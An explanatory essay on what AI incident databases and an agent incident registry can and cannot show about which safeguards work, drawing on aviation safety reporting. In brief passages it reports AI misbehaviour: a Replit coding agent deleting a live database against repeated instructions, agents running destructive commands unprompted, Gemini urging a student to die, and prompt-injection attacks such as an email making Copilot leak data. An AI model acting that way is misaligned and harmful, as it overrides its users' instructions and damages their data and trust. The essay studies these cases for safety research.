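# Using AI incident databases to find out which safeguards work

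## What AI incident databases record and what it means for a safeguard to work

AI incident databases are public collections of reports about events in which an AI system contributed to harm, such as a wrongful arrest after a false face match or a phone scam with a cloned voice. The people who run them took the idea from aviation and computer security, where shared records of accidents and flaws help engineers avoid repeating them. It is harder to use these records to find out which safeguards work. A safeguard is a measure in place before an event that is meant to prevent or limit harm, such as a filter on a chatbot's replies or a rule that a person must approve every payment.

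In November 2024, news outlets reported that a 29-year-old graduate student had asked Google's chatbot Gemini for help with homework about the problems of ageing adults. After a normal start to the conversation, Gemini called him "a burden on society" and asked him to die. He told CBS News that he was deeply shaken. The coverage became a database record, which is included in *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026), a study that pools three incident databases. The study labels the provider as Google, the harm as psychological, and the risk type as exposure to toxic content. It gives the date as 13 November 2024, the date under which the database lists the event.

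The only line in their entry about safeguards is Google's statement that Gemini has safety filters. A reader learns that filters existed and that a threatening message reached a student anyway. The entry doesn't include how many such messages the filters had stopped that month, or how many students had got homework help without trouble.

### The main collections

The AI Incident Database (AIID) belongs to the Responsible AI Collaborative, a tax-exempt organisation that exists to run it. Sean McGregor, who launched the database, set out the plan in a 2021 paper, *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents*. The aim was to make similar AI failures less likely to recur. According to *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024), he modelled it on the catalogue in which security researchers give each known software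 vulnerability a single agreed number. The 2024 paper draws on seven years of editing the database to describe its uses and editorial difficulties, but does not measure whether it has prevented any failures from recurring.

AIID's material comes from press reports, legal allegations and other public disclosures. Anyone may submit an event, and the site advises people to submit when in doubt. By the end of July 2026 the incident numbers had reached 1618, according to *AI Incident Roundup* by the database's lead editor, Atherton (2026). He had added 148 of them since the start of May. At least 15 of those concern Kosovo, because he noticed some manipulated election videos there and worked backwards through the local press. He warns readers not to take such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs. The site's leaderboard credits him with 902 incidents and the next named contributor with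 93, so what AIID contains depends a good deal on what one person chooses to look into.

The largest collection, the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM), is mostly automated. An expert group at the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, develops it with funding from the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news platform called Event Registry processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. AIM then looks for events that meet the OECD's definitions of an incident or hazard. The OECD (2025) counts about 17,048 incidents and hazards on a page that it keeps updating and whose newest entries date from September 2026.

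AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) publishes a hand-curated repository that also accepts submissions from the public. Allmendinger and colleagues count 2,872 incidents since 2016 in AIID and AIAAIC together. AIID had numbered just over 1,600 incidents by then, so more than a thousand must appear only in AIAAIC.

The MIT AI Incident Tracker uses language models to label every incident in AIID by cause, type of risk and severity. It doesn't collect incidents itself, so its size depends on AIID's, and the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* directs anyone with a new report to AIID. In a pilot for the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two expert reviewers independently labelled the same ten incidents. Their agreement on the severity of the harm scored 0.31, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.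 The sample is tiny, but the low agreement matters because reliable severity labels would help in judging safeguards that limit harm without preventing it.

Smaller collections cover particular fields, among them the Political Deepfakes Incidents Database and, for AI agents, the Agent Incident Registry.

### Near harm, and how reports become a count

The databases have different criteria for what to include. AIID accepts any "alleged harm or near harm event" that implicates an AI system. One of its earliest entries, Incident 8, concerns Uber's self-driving cars running red lights. AIAAIC also includes events that only potentially cause harm, according to a comparison of definitions in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026). The OECD calls an event an "incident" only if it led to actual harm to health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property,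 communities or the environment. It files events that could plausibly lead to harm under "hazards". For instance, OECD software labelled a news story warning about AI's potential for espionage and deepfakes a hazard because no one had yet been harmed.

When a safeguard works, the result is a near miss, an event that could have caused harm but did not. For example, an AI agent might try to send a company's money to a fraudster and be stopped by the approval step. A list restricted to actual harm leaves out near misses, so it contains only cases where the safeguards failed, at least in part, or where there were none. AIID's wider definition would include the blocked payment, but only if somebody made it public, and companies have little reason to announce that an agent almost gave away their money. Sidhu and colleagues note that mature high-risk industries collect near misses systematically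 and that AI has no widely adopted equivalent.

Database editors must also decide whether to count related harms as one incident or several. AIID groups all the reports about one event under one incident number; in 2024 it had more than 3,000 reports on some 750 incidents, or about four each. Its editors proposed the term "variant" for a further event with the same causes, similar harms and the same systems as a known incident. Some cases are hard to settle with any rule. Dutch authorities, relying partly on a discriminatory algorithm, wrongly accused families of childcare benefit fraud, and many children ended up in foster care. Paeth and colleagues ask whether this is one incident or one for each family. AIID lists it as one. It also gives one number each to the reported banning of more than 8,000 Discord users over harmless images and to a scam that cost one Washington man $13,000.

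Incidents can also enter the database years after they happen. Incident 1476, a wrongful arrest in Maryland in June 2021, was added in the middle of 2026. Our World in Data charts AIID's yearly totals in *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) and cautions that the figures for past years keep changing. Anyone who compares the year before a safeguard with the year after it may therefore get a different answer depending on when they download the data.

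### What pooling does to the numbers

Allmendinger and colleagues best show how much an incident count depends on who does the counting. They took copies of AIID, AIAAIC and AIM in early September 2026 and joined records that shared an AIID number or a link to the same article. A language model then read the summary of every AIM event that neither curated database covered, and kept the event only if harm had occurred and an AI system had contributed to it. Software grouped records with similar wording and dates within 45 days of each other, and the model judged which of them described the same incident. Because a wrong merge erases an incident while a missed merge leaves a duplicate, the model was told to keep records apart when unsure, which biases the total upwards.

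After screening and merging, the three databases yielded 9,001 incidents since January 2016, of which 2,872 came from AIID and AIAAIC and 6,129 came from AIM alone. The OECD's own page showed about 17,000 entries that same month. Anyone who read that page as a count of harms would get nearly double the merged total.

The figure in the study's subtitle, 1,901, is smaller again because it covers only incidents involving companies that file reports with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. The researchers needed those filings to check whether companies had warned their investors about the kinds of harm that later occurred. They excluded 6,771 incidents in which no such company had provided or deployed the system, and another 329 that lacked a usable filing from before or after the event. The remaining 1,901 suit the question about disclosure (half of them belong to a type of risk that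 the company never disclosed), but they are an unrepresentative sample of AI harm. Misuse by malicious actors makes up 43% of the 9,001 incidents but only 8% of the 1,901, largely because many records of scams and deepfakes name no company at all. The share of failures of the AI system itself rises from 13% to 30%. OpenAI is excluded because it is privately held, although the records link it to more incidents than any company in the sample except Alphabet.

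The selection removes most of the cases with a deliberate attacker, where it matters most to know whether a safeguard works. A study of safeguards that started from the 1,901 cases would mostly cover malfunctions at a few very large firms, since five companies account for 76% of those cases.

The pooled data also have gaps in timing, with a start date for the harm in only 4,276 of the 9,001 incidents. For the rest, the researchers use the date under which a database lists the event. This matters little for a study of annual filings, and the researchers found that their results held under either kind of date. But it could make a before-and-after test of a safeguard unreliable, such as a comparison of the month before a software update with the month after.

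### What it means for a safeguard to work

A count of incidents is not yet a rate. To get a rate, one divides the number of harmful events by the exposure, which is the amount of opportunity for harm: miles driven, conversations held, attacks attempted. A safeguard's effectiveness is the proportion by which it lowers that rate, compared with the same situation without it:

effectiveness = 1 − (harm rate with the safeguard ÷ harm rate without it)

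A value of 1 means that the safeguard stops all the harm, 0 means that it does nothing, and a negative value means that it makes matters worse. Take an invented chatbot whose maker adds a filter while the product is growing fast:

- Without the filter: 20 harmful replies in 1 million conversations, or 20 per million.
- With the filter: 20 harmful replies in 4 million conversations, or 5 per million.

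The effectiveness is 1 − 5/20, or 75%. But the number of harmful replies is the same in both periods, so a database that listed every one of them would show no change.

No database lists every incident. Atherton told TIME that journalists cover only some incidents and that not all of those reach AIID. The share of incidents that reach the database is the reporting rate. If it stays the same in both periods, it cancels out of the formula. If it halves because newspapers lose interest in rude chatbots, a filter that does nothing will look 50% effective. The OECD offers one correction, a chart of incidents as a percentage of all AI events in the news. By that measure incidents have declined, even as they seem to attract more attention. But exposure has to mean how much AI is used, and the amount of news about AI is a poor stand-in for that.

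Once the filter is on, nobody can observe "the same situation without it", which here means what those same 4 million conversations would have produced with the filter off. This unobserved alternative is called the counterfactual, and researchers can only estimate it. Paeth and colleagues describe a similar problem in deciding whether an AI system caused a harm at all. That requires knowing whether the harm would have happened but for the system's behaviour, which they think is sometimes impossible to determine, even where the law requires companies to report. Judging a safeguard also requires estimating what would have happened without the safeguard.

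The usual way to estimate the counterfactual is to find something similar that lacks the safeguard, such as another company's product, other customers, or the same product last year. This estimate can be wrong because of confounding, which occurs when the guarded and unguarded cases differ in some other way that also affects harm. Suppose the chatbot's maker had switched the filter on only for business accounts. Business customers mostly ask for help with spreadsheets and would have seen 5 harmful replies per million with or without a filter, while the unfiltered public sees 20. The formula again gives 75%, even though the filter did nothing. More data would not help, because the same comparison across a billion conversations would still give about 75%.

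A safeguard is also easy to confuse with a response, which is what a company, court or regulator did after an incident. Incident records describe responses fairly often. Allmendinger and colleagues mention that the robotaxi company Cruise recalled the software of all 950 of its vehicles after an accident in October 2023, and that Meta shut down Facebook's face recognition eight months after a court approved a $650 million privacy settlement. A response may add a safeguard, but announcing the response is not evidence that the safeguard works.

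What happens after a company adds a safeguard can be poor evidence of whether the safeguard works, as Snap's chatbot My AI shows. Snap announced new safety measures for it in April 2023, around the time that testers found it giving inappropriate advice to users posing as minors. That August, My AI posted an unintelligible image to Snapchat's Stories feature on its own, alarming some users, and Snap blamed a software glitch. A filter on advice to teenagers would not prevent a glitch in posting images, so the August event is not evidence about whether the filter worked, though a simple tally would count it as an incident after a fix. If the rest of the year had passed without incident, that would not have shown whether the filter worked either, unless we also knew roughly how many teenagers were asking for advice and how many bad answers anyone would have reported.

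There are roughly four views, which partly overlap, on what incident databases can contribute to finding out which safeguards work. The first is that shared reports can answer the question if they are numerous and detailed enough. The second is that the reports can suggest safeguards worth trying but cannot measure their effect. The third is that incidents mean little unless they are compared with how much people use the system. The fourth is that attackers adapt to whatever blocks them, so a finding about a safeguard starts to go out of date as soon as they notice the safeguard.

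## The view that shared reports can show which safeguards work

In October 1974, a United Airlines flight had an incident that foreshadowed the crash of TWA Flight 514 two months later, but United shared the news only inside the company. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* includes both events in its history of the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). NASA and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, set up the system in April 1976, sixteen months after the crash.

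The hope that AI incident databases can show which safeguards work draws heavily on aviation's example. The argument is roughly that each company sees only a few of its own failures and has good reasons to keep quiet about them. If companies pool their reports, including near misses, experts can see which failures recur across companies and what, if anything, stopped them. They can then work out the causes of each case, choose a safeguard that would have broken the chain of events, and check later reports to see whether the problem goes away. Aviation became much safer without randomised trials. The method should suit AI fairly well, since many companies build on the same few models and so share those models' flaws.

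### How aviation gets people to report

Pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew, mechanics and dispatchers voluntarily send ASRS reports of unsafe events and of hazards that have not hurt anyone yet. NASA runs the system, so a pilot doesn't have to report a mistake to the agency that can suspend their licence. According to AOPA, a US pilots' association, naming NASA as the recipient helped build the trust that the system depends on.

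Sending a report also earns limited immunity. The FAA may still find that the pilot broke a rule, but it imposes no fine or suspension if the case meets these conditions:

- The breach was inadvertent.
- It involved no crime or accident, and it did not reveal a lack of competence.
- The FAA has not found the same person in violation during the previous five years.
- The person sent the report within ten days of the breach, or of becoming aware of it.

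Two analysts from a staff of experienced pilots, controllers and mechanics screen each report within five working days. The staff merge reports about the same event into one record, pick out those that deserve fuller study, and code them against a fixed set of categories. An analyst may telephone the reporter to clear up anything vague and ask what the crew noticed, what they tried and what finally caught the error. The staff then remove whatever could identify the person and destroy the originals. The editors of AI incident databases work mostly from press reports and have no equivalent of that phone call.

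ASRS can't order repairs, but when a report describes a fixable hazard, it alerts whoever has the authority to fix it. By the end of 2023 it had received 2,068,784 reports and sent 7,436 alerts. After one alert that year, Los Angeles airport agreed to enlarge a painted X on a stretch of closed pavement and move it closer to the runway edge. Another alert concerned two charts that showed different directions for the same holding pattern, and the FAA agreed to correct them.

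NASA lists both as successes. That seems fair for the charts, because correcting a chart removes the error. The bigger X is a safeguard, and it works if fewer pilots mistake that pavement for a taxiway after the repainting than before, but the briefing gives no figures on this.

*Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)*, an entry in SKYbrary, an online reference work on aviation safety, urges caution with statistical claims based only on how common a kind of report is. Reporting is voluntary, and people's reasons for reporting change. For example, many airlines that monitor flight data now encourage crews to send the airline a written report, and SKYbrary expects this to affect how crews use ASRS. Also, only the reports that analysts select for fuller study enter the public database.

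The number of reports can be a very misleading measure of danger. In US aviation, it rose while flying became safer. The FAA's *ASRS*, a paper on the case for confidential reporting, dates the 500,000th report to shortly before April 2001 and puts the total above 558,000 about a year later, or roughly 58,000 reports a year. In 2018 the system received 99,010. Over the two decades to 2018, deaths per 100 million passengers on US commercial flights fell by 95%, according to the FAA's *Out Front on Airline Safety* (2018).

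### How the Commercial Aviation Safety Team chose its measures

ASRS collects warnings, while a different body, the Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST), was responsible for choosing safeguards. CAST brings together US regulators, airlines, manufacturers and unions. It began work in 1997, after US airlines had 13 major fatal accidents in 30 months that killed 841 people. A White House commission had asked for an 80% cut in the fatal accident rate within ten years. Robert Matthews, an FAA analyst who took part, described CAST's method in AeroSafety World (2007).

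CAST first compiled a baseline of accidents from 1987 to 1996 that had killed people or destroyed an aircraft. It then studied the deadliest types one at a time, starting with "controlled flight into terrain", in which a crew flies a working aircraft into the ground. A team laid out the sequence of events in ten well-documented investigation reports from several countries. They marked every point where somebody had done the wrong thing or failed to do the right one, including some that the original investigators had not spelled out. They then proposed measures for each problem, 106 in all, and scored how effective each would be.

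A second team then asked whether each candidate was feasible: whether the technology existed, who would pay, how long it would take, whether it needed new regulation, and whether the public would accept it. Other teams went through the same steps for crashes on approach and landing (192 candidates), loss of control in flight (292), turbulence and runway collisions. CAST counts more than 900 proposals altogether in its overview slides. After proposals were merged or discarded, 70 measures made it into the plan.

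A permanent group of analysts weighted each past accident by its severity, estimated how much each measure would have reduced the risk of that accident, and tracked how widely the industry had adopted the measures. As a simplified example with invented numbers, suppose a warning device would have removed 80% of the risk of a particular crash, and half the fleet now carries it. The analysts would credit the plan with removing 40% of that crash's risk. Adding this up over all the accidents, they estimated that the plan had removed 73% of the risk by the end of the government's 2007 fiscal year.

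They put the cost at $540 million over 13 years and the savings from avoided accidents at more than $670 million a year. Even if the true savings were only a tenth as large, they would come to about $870 million over the 13 years, more than the plan cost. The best argument for CAST's approach is probably that an industry choosing cheap measures against expensive disasters can be quite wrong about how well each measure works and still save money.

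### How much of the fall in deaths belongs to the plan

The 73% is a modelled estimate of how much of the risk in past accidents the measures would remove at the level of adoption reached in 2007. The AeroSafety World article opens by presenting it as a decline that had already happened. CAST's members proposed the measures, scored them and added up the scores.

CAST's slides show that the five-year moving average of recorded fatal accidents per departure fell by 82% between 1996 and 2007. The FAA reports that fatality risk fell by 83% from 1998 to 2008. Flying became much safer, and since CAST measured accidents per departure, the fall in its figure doesn't come from fewer flights.

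But CAST expected its plan to cut the risk by only 74%, and not until 2020. The recorded rate had already fallen further than that by 2007, with 23 of the 70 measures unfinished. Either the plan worked better than expected or something else helped. The FAA credits the 83% drop to CAST's work "along with new aircraft, regulations, and other activities". SKYbrary's *CAST Safety Enhancements Plan* credits the whole drop to the measures.

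The starting date also makes the plan look more effective than it was. CAST was created because of an unusually bad run of crashes, and the crash rate tends to fall after such a run even if nobody does anything. Some of the measures might also have come into use without CAST, since airlines were buying newer aircraft anyway.

If I had to answer yes or no, I would lean in CAST's favor, but the figures don't support a percentage.

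The measures targeted the main causes of past crashes, and the FAA reports that crashes from several of those causes, such as flight into terrain, have almost disappeared. So the measures probably caused much of the drop in crashes.

One smaller episode supports the view better than the headline numbers do. Terrain warning systems alert pilots who are flying too close to the ground. Voluntary reports to a data-sharing programme, which covers operators with 99% of US air carrier operations, showed that the systems sometimes sounded when crews saw no danger and that pilots were starting to ignore them. Analysts worked out what set off the false alarms, CAST adopted two measures against them, and reports of nuisance alerts dropped. The shared reports therefore revealed that a safeguard was losing its effect, and why. The drop in reports is weaker evidence that the measures worked, since pilots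 may also have tired of reporting the alarms. A change in which airlines were taking part is unlikely to explain the drop, given the programme's wide coverage.

### Six ways in which AI leads to harm

CAST could sort crashes into a few types and give each type its own team. AI's closest equivalent to that sorting is in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, by Hoffmann (2025) of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre at Georgetown University. She started with more than 200 incidents from AIID that CSET had already studied in depth. She examined each incident's "chain of harm", the series of events that leads from the use of an AI system to somebody being hurt, and found six recurring patterns. Those incidents had not been chosen at random, so she then tested the patterns on a random sample of 200.

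| Mechanism | Example | Safeguards that Hoffmann discusses |
|---|---|---|
| Harm by design: the developer means the system to do harm | Apps that make fake nude images of real people | Bans on some uses; strict oversight of military and police uses |
| Misuse: a user turns an ordinary system to harm | Criminals writing malware with ChatGPT | Limits on outputs and access; tests that simulate misuse |
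| Attacks on AI systems: an attacker manipulates the system | Prompts that get round a chatbot's rules | Backup checks, so that no vital decision rests on one input |
| AI failure: the system makes errors or shows bias | A faulty algorithm in Arkansas that cut disabled people's hours of home care | Testing and audits; complaints procedures with human review |
| Failure of human oversight: the person in charge misses the error | Drivers who get less than a second to take over from an autopilot | Designs that allow for human attention and reaction times |
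| Integration harm: a working system does damage in its setting | Starbucks scheduling software that left staff with erratic hours | Impact assessments before use, with the people affected |

Hoffmann argues from this that no single kind of safeguard is enough. Security measures may reduce misuse, but they would not have stopped the Starbucks software from giving staff erratic hours. Better testing can reduce errors, but it does not make a tired supervisor more alert. Much of the harm in the database involves simple systems built for one purpose, so rules that apply only to the most capable models would miss it.

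The cases can reveal a lot about how a particular safeguard fails. Immigrants to the United Kingdom can prove their English with a test run by the company ETS, which used voice recognition to catch people sitting the test for others. The software flagged 97% of the recordings as suspicious. As a safeguard, ETS required two members of staff to agree before a result became invalid. The reviewers still declared more than half of the flagged tests invalid, and the government cancelled visas because of those decisions. Hoffmann thinks the reviewers probably trusted the machine too much. A CAST team could use a case like this because it describes the safeguard, how it failed and a likely reason.

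But Hoffmann has to look outside the incident records to find out whether a fix would work. She cites discouraging research on the obvious remedies for overtrust. In some cases, explaining the AI's output to the people who check it has made their biases worse. People who knew more about AI tended to distrust its advice too much, and their decisions became less accurate.

Many records also contain too little detail to show even which kind of safeguard is needed. In 48 of the 200 incidents in her random sample, Hoffmann could not tell whether somebody had built the system to do harm or had misused an ordinary one. The safeguard would need to target developers in the first case and users in the second. She also warns that her sample has the same bias towards newsworthy cases as the database.

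Her remedy is a legal duty to report incidents, with details about the AI system involved. Aviation's reporting system is voluntary, but it can offer immunity to people who report because the FAA has penalties it can waive. A voluntary AI system would need an authority that could offer something similar.

### Counting what companies did after an incident

In *When AI Fails, What Works?*, Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) make the most direct attempt so far to learn about safeguards from AI incidents. They gathered 9,705 news articles from AIM, AIID and AIAAIC. They then had a language model, GPT-5-mini, list what anyone had done about the problem in each article, and instructed it not to infer anything the article didn't state. It found at least one such action in about 6,900 articles (the paper gives both 6,893 and 6,902).

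The researchers then needed categories. The MIT AI Risk Mitigation Taxonomy already sorted 831 measures from 13 published frameworks into four groups: governance, technical security, operational processes, and transparency. Its makers worked from the frameworks and not from incidents. Popchanovska and colleagues had GPT-5-mini draft categories from the extracted actions, in batches of 2,000 incidents, and compared the drafts with the MIT taxonomy by hand. What didn't fit became nine new subcategories. Two of them, on investigating incidents and on training and support, went into existing groups. The other seven make up four new groups:

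- **Corrective and restrictive actions**, such as switching off a feature or pausing a launch.
- **Legal, regulatory and enforcement actions**, such as lawsuits, court orders and government investigations.
- **Financial, economic and market controls**, such as compensation or a ban on buying from a supplier.
- **Avoidance and denial**, in which a company rejects responsibility or disputes that any harm occurred.

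Finally, the model gave each text up to five labels from the full list of 32 subcategories, which produced 23,994 labels. The researchers checked 300 texts by hand and revised the instructions until they were satisfied with the results, but they give no error rate. They report that different instructions changed each category's share by only 1–3%, which suggests that the labels are consistent, though they could still be wrong.

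The paper's most prominent figure is a 67% increase in the "coverage" of the original subcategories, which a hurried reader could take for a finding about safety. It compares two piles of labels, 9,629 in the new subcategories and 14,365 in the old ones:

- New labels divided by old labels: 9,629 ÷ 14,365 = 67%
- New labels as a share of all labels: 9,629 ÷ 23,994 = 40%

The second figure is easier to interpret. Two in five of the labels describe something that the MIT taxonomy had no place for.

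Neither figure shows whether any of the actions reduced harm, because the researchers collected no data on later harm. Although its title is about what works, the study counts the actions that newspapers reported people taking.

In their worked example, the model extracted nine actions by YouTube from one article, including removing more than 50 channels, stopping adverts on more than 3.5 million videos, and apologising. The article's headline was "YouTube Kids app is STILL showing disturbing videos". The dataset counts all nine actions as mitigation, regardless of what children saw afterwards. It also counts a flat denial, although the researchers describe denial as a way of limiting liability rather than reducing harm.

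Even an action that clearly ended a problem may reveal little about safeguards. Air Canada suspended its chatbot after the bot's mistake left the airline owing a customer about $480. The suspension prevented further mistakes only by taking the chatbot out of use, which doesn't help a company that wants to keep one running.

The label counts are also an unreliable measure of how common each action is. The researchers processed the three collections separately and do not describe merging articles about the same event. A famous case can therefore add its labels to the counts several times, while an obscure one adds them once, or not at all if the article mentions no action.

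The researchers call their taxonomy "primarily descriptive and evaluative", and the first word is accurate. The taxonomy is useful as a description because it records what organisations do under pressure, which differs a good deal from what the frameworks recommend. A regulator could use the list to draw up the options on a reporting form, so that companies describe their actions in comparable terms. Because the data are public, someone planning a proper test could also search them for, say, every chatbot whose maker restricted a feature after an incident. They could then ask those companies for the number of conversations and harmful replies before and after the change.

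## The view that incident records can suggest safeguards but not measure their effect

Some researchers use incident records only to learn how AI systems fail, so that people can design safeguards and test them elsewhere. One well-documented case is enough to prove that a failure can happen, even if many others went unreported. But to claim that a safeguard prevents half of such failures, researchers also need to know about the cases where nothing went wrong, which people rarely record.

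Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) make this case in *The Agent Incident Registry*, using their catalogue of 487 records of incidents involving AI agents. Such agents act in the world, by running code, sending emails or driving, instead of only producing text. Where the sources allowed, the researchers noted which safeguards were in place and whether they held, but they rule out using the catalogue to estimate how well safeguards work.

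### How the registry collects and codes incidents

The researchers searched 17 kinds of source, including other incident databases, security advisories, press reports and court records, and found 602 candidates. A curator reviewed possible duplicates and merged 115 of them, which left 487 records of events that became public between 2022 and early September 2026. Each record needs a source that the team retrieved and a word-for-word quotation to support it. The team left out another 52 leads that lacked such a source.

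One curator made or settled the original labels. A second person checked every record but could see the existing labels, so the researchers report no measure of agreement between coders.

The coding separates realised harm, which a real person or organisation suffered, from demonstrated harm, which somebody only showed to be possible. One realised case is from July 2025, when a coding agent on the software platform Replit reportedly deleted a live database after repeated instructions not to change anything. A month earlier, researchers showed that a crafted email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data without the user clicking on anything in it. This case counts as demonstrated because no source documented harm to a customer.

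Each record also has a label for how the event became public:

- In the wild, meaning that somebody observed a real attack or attempt: 110 records, 92 with realised harm.
- Safety failure, meaning that the agent went wrong without an attacker: 92 records, 87 with realised harm.
- Responsible disclosure, meaning that somebody found a weakness in a product and reported it: 199 records, 2 with realised harm.
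- Research demonstration: 86 records, 3 with realised harm.

Overall, 38% of the records involve realised harm, but that figure mostly reflects how many records came by each route. If security researchers publish twice as many demonstrations next year, the percentage will fall without any agent becoming safer. A single contributor can also change it. The main analysis covers the 336 records in which a generative AI system itself took the action, and 24% of those involve realised harm. One independent research site supplied 75 of the 336, none with realised harm, and excluding them raises the share to 31%.

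### Safeguards that hold leave few records

Kumar and colleagues observe that "controls that hold are seldom reported". The same thing happens in hospitals. *Analysis of health care professionals' incident reports on medical devices in Croatia* cites research that found staff usually don't report a safety problem if they can fix it.

Reporting successful attacks more often than stopped ones can badly distort the records. Suppose that two companies each face 1,000 attacks on their agents. Company A's filter stops 900 and company B's stops 500. Half of the successful attacks become public, but only 1% of the stopped attacks do.

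- Company A has 50 public failures and 9 public successes, so its filter failed in 85% of its records.
- Company B has 250 public failures and 5 public successes, so its filter failed in 98% of its records.

Although filter A stops nine attacks in ten, it fails in nearly all of its public records. It still looks better than filter B. But suppose B's security team blogs about the attacks it has stopped, so that 10% of them become public. B then has 250 public failures and 50 public successes, a failure rate of 83%, which makes it look slightly better than A even though it is the worse filter.

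Nobody knows what share of AI agent incidents gets reported, and in medicine the share varies widely. *The impact of a standardized incident reporting system in the perioperative setting*, a study of incident reports from surgical care, cites earlier research estimating that staff report between 4% and 50% of adverse events. A hospital with 100 reports might therefore have had 200 adverse events or 2,500. The study concludes that voluntary reports are unreliable for monitoring performance but useful for identifying areas that need work. NASA similarly warns against using its aviation reports to estimate how often things go wrong.

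The reporting rate also depends on who is involved. Allmendinger and colleagues note that databases built on media coverage miss unreported incidents and over-represent large, English-speaking companies. So if a famous company's safeguard is compared with an obscure company's, the difference in recorded incidents may partly reflect press coverage.

Incident records can still refute a strong claim about a safeguard. If a vendor says that its approval step can't be bypassed, one well-documented bypass proves the vendor wrong, but it doesn't show how often bypasses happen.

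### What 390 missing outcomes do to an estimate

Even if the 487 records were a perfect sample of what happens to AI agents, they would provide little evidence about safeguards, because the sources for 390 of them don't include what happened to any safeguard. The researchers code this as unknown, since a safeguard may have been in place even if the reporter didn't mention it.

Suppose that we want to know in what share of the records a control held. The most cautious approach is to work out the lowest and highest answers that the missing information allows. If a control held in none of the 97 records with a stated outcome, then the total is at least 0 and at most 390:

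- Lowest possible share: 0 ÷ 487 = 0%
- Highest possible share: 390 ÷ 487 = 80%

If a control instead held in all 97, the share would lie between 20% and 100%. The range is 80 percentage points wide whatever the 97 records contain.

Collecting more records of the same kind wouldn't narrow this range. The economist Charles Manski, who developed much of the theory of such bounds, explains why in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026). A larger sample reduces random error, but the new records have missing outcomes too. If the registry doubled in size and four in five sources still didn't report the outcome, the range would still be 80 points wide. Only better data or a believable assumption about the missing outcomes can narrow it.

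The 390 records that don't mention a safeguard probably differ from the 97 that do, because journalists and security researchers have more reason to mention a safeguard when its failure is part of the story.

Bounds can be informative when less is missing. Kumar and colleagues were unsure in 113 records whether the agent itself took the harmful action. They calculated bounds by resolving all of these cases one way and then the other, which put the share of agent actions with realised harm between 27% and 42%, a usable range. They left safeguard outcomes out of their quantitative analysis.

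Researchers can estimate a safeguard's effect by assuming the values that incident records lack, but the result may then depend entirely on those assumptions. In *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, Srivastava and Sah (2026) discuss the trading firm Knight Capital, whose faulty software lost $440 million in 45 minutes in 2012. They calculate that kill switches and human approval of unusual orders would have cut the expected loss by 83%. They assume that a software failure has a 90% chance of causing harm without this oversight and a 15% chance with it, and the 83% is 1 − 15/90. The incident supplies the dollar figures but no evidence about the 15%. Srivastava and Sah call the case illustrative and say that their framework still needs empirical validation, so the calculation shouldn't count as a measurement.

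### Why 8% against 54% is weak evidence for human approval

One popular safeguard is to require a person to confirm an agent's important actions before it takes them. Among the 336 registry records in the main analysis, realised harm occurred in 8% of those with such an approval step and 54% of those where the agent was fully autonomous. If we treated these percentages as harm rates, we would conclude that approval is 85% effective (1 − 8/54).

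Splitting the records by how the events became public changes the picture:

| How the event became public | Harm with an approval step | Harm with full autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Real attack or safety failure | 2 of 2 | 30 of 33 |
| Disclosed weakness or research demonstration | 0 of 23 | 2 of 26 |
| All records | 2 of 25 (8%) | 32 of 59 (54%) |

Almost all the records with an approval step come from people looking for weaknesses, who rarely hurt anybody. More than half of the fully autonomous records come from real attacks and failures, which mostly become public because they hurt somebody. The large gap disappears within each row of the table.

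If the approval-gated records had come by the same mix of routes as the fully autonomous ones, with the share of harm on each route unchanged, 56% of them (33 in 59) would involve realised harm, slightly more than for full autonomy. Kumar and colleagues make a similar adjustment across all 487 records and get 41% with approval and 45% with full autonomy. They don't draw conclusions from those figures either, because the adjustment rests on one or two real-world events with an approval step.

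These records do not show that approval is useless. We would expect only two real-world records if approval steps worked extremely well, but also if few agents in use had them or if companies did not disclose their failures.

The coding may add a further bias, because the autonomy label describes what the agent did in the event, not how the product was supposed to work. An agent that normally asks for approval but acted without it could therefore get a more autonomous label, and some failures of the approval safeguard would then be counted in another category.

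The registry's public website makes this mistake more likely. Enkrypt AI's *Agent Incident Registry* (2026) tells regulators and insurers that they can look up which events caused realised harm and "at which autonomy levels". It also says that the registry doesn't provide base rates for agents in use. An insurer who missed that sentence could easily give customers a large discount for having an approval step, based on two incidents.

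### Turning recorded failures into tests

The researchers instead recommend comparing recorded failures with the tests that developers already run. They try this on InjecAgent, a benchmark with 1,054 cases. Each case hides an attacker's instruction in something the agent retrieves, such as a web page or an email, and tests whether the agent obeys it.

Kumar and colleagues sorted these cases into the registry's twelve types of system and found that they fit only three: enterprise assistants, browser agents and coding agents. Every case includes an attacker, so the benchmark has no equivalent of the 92 safety failures in which an agent did damage unprompted, such as by running destructive commands or publishing something without being asked. To cover those, a test designer would have to vary the workload, the permissions or the state of the system and check whether the agent does something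 destructive without an attacker.

This is a good use of incident records because it requires only that such failures happen, whether the 92 cases are 1% or 50% of the true total. Because that share is unknown, the counts can't determine which tests deserve the most money, as the researchers point out. The finding is a little unfair to InjecAgent, which was built to test one kind of attack and does so. The criticism applies better to a company that runs InjecAgent and concludes that its agent is safe.

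The researchers disclose that their employer sells security products for AI agents, which gives them a commercial interest. They also use the registry to supply scenarios for their own method of attacking agents in tests. A finding that an existing benchmark misses important failures suits such a business. Their refusal to estimate how effective safeguards are is more credible because a security vendor would presumably want to publish a figure like 85%.

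*RealHarm* (Le Jeune, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tests safeguards on recorded incidents. The team, from the AI testing company Giskard, reviewed more than 700 incidents from AIID and other sources and found 68 chatbot conversations documented well enough to replay. They then rewrote each conversation to remove the chatbot's misbehaviour and ran both versions through ten moderation systems.

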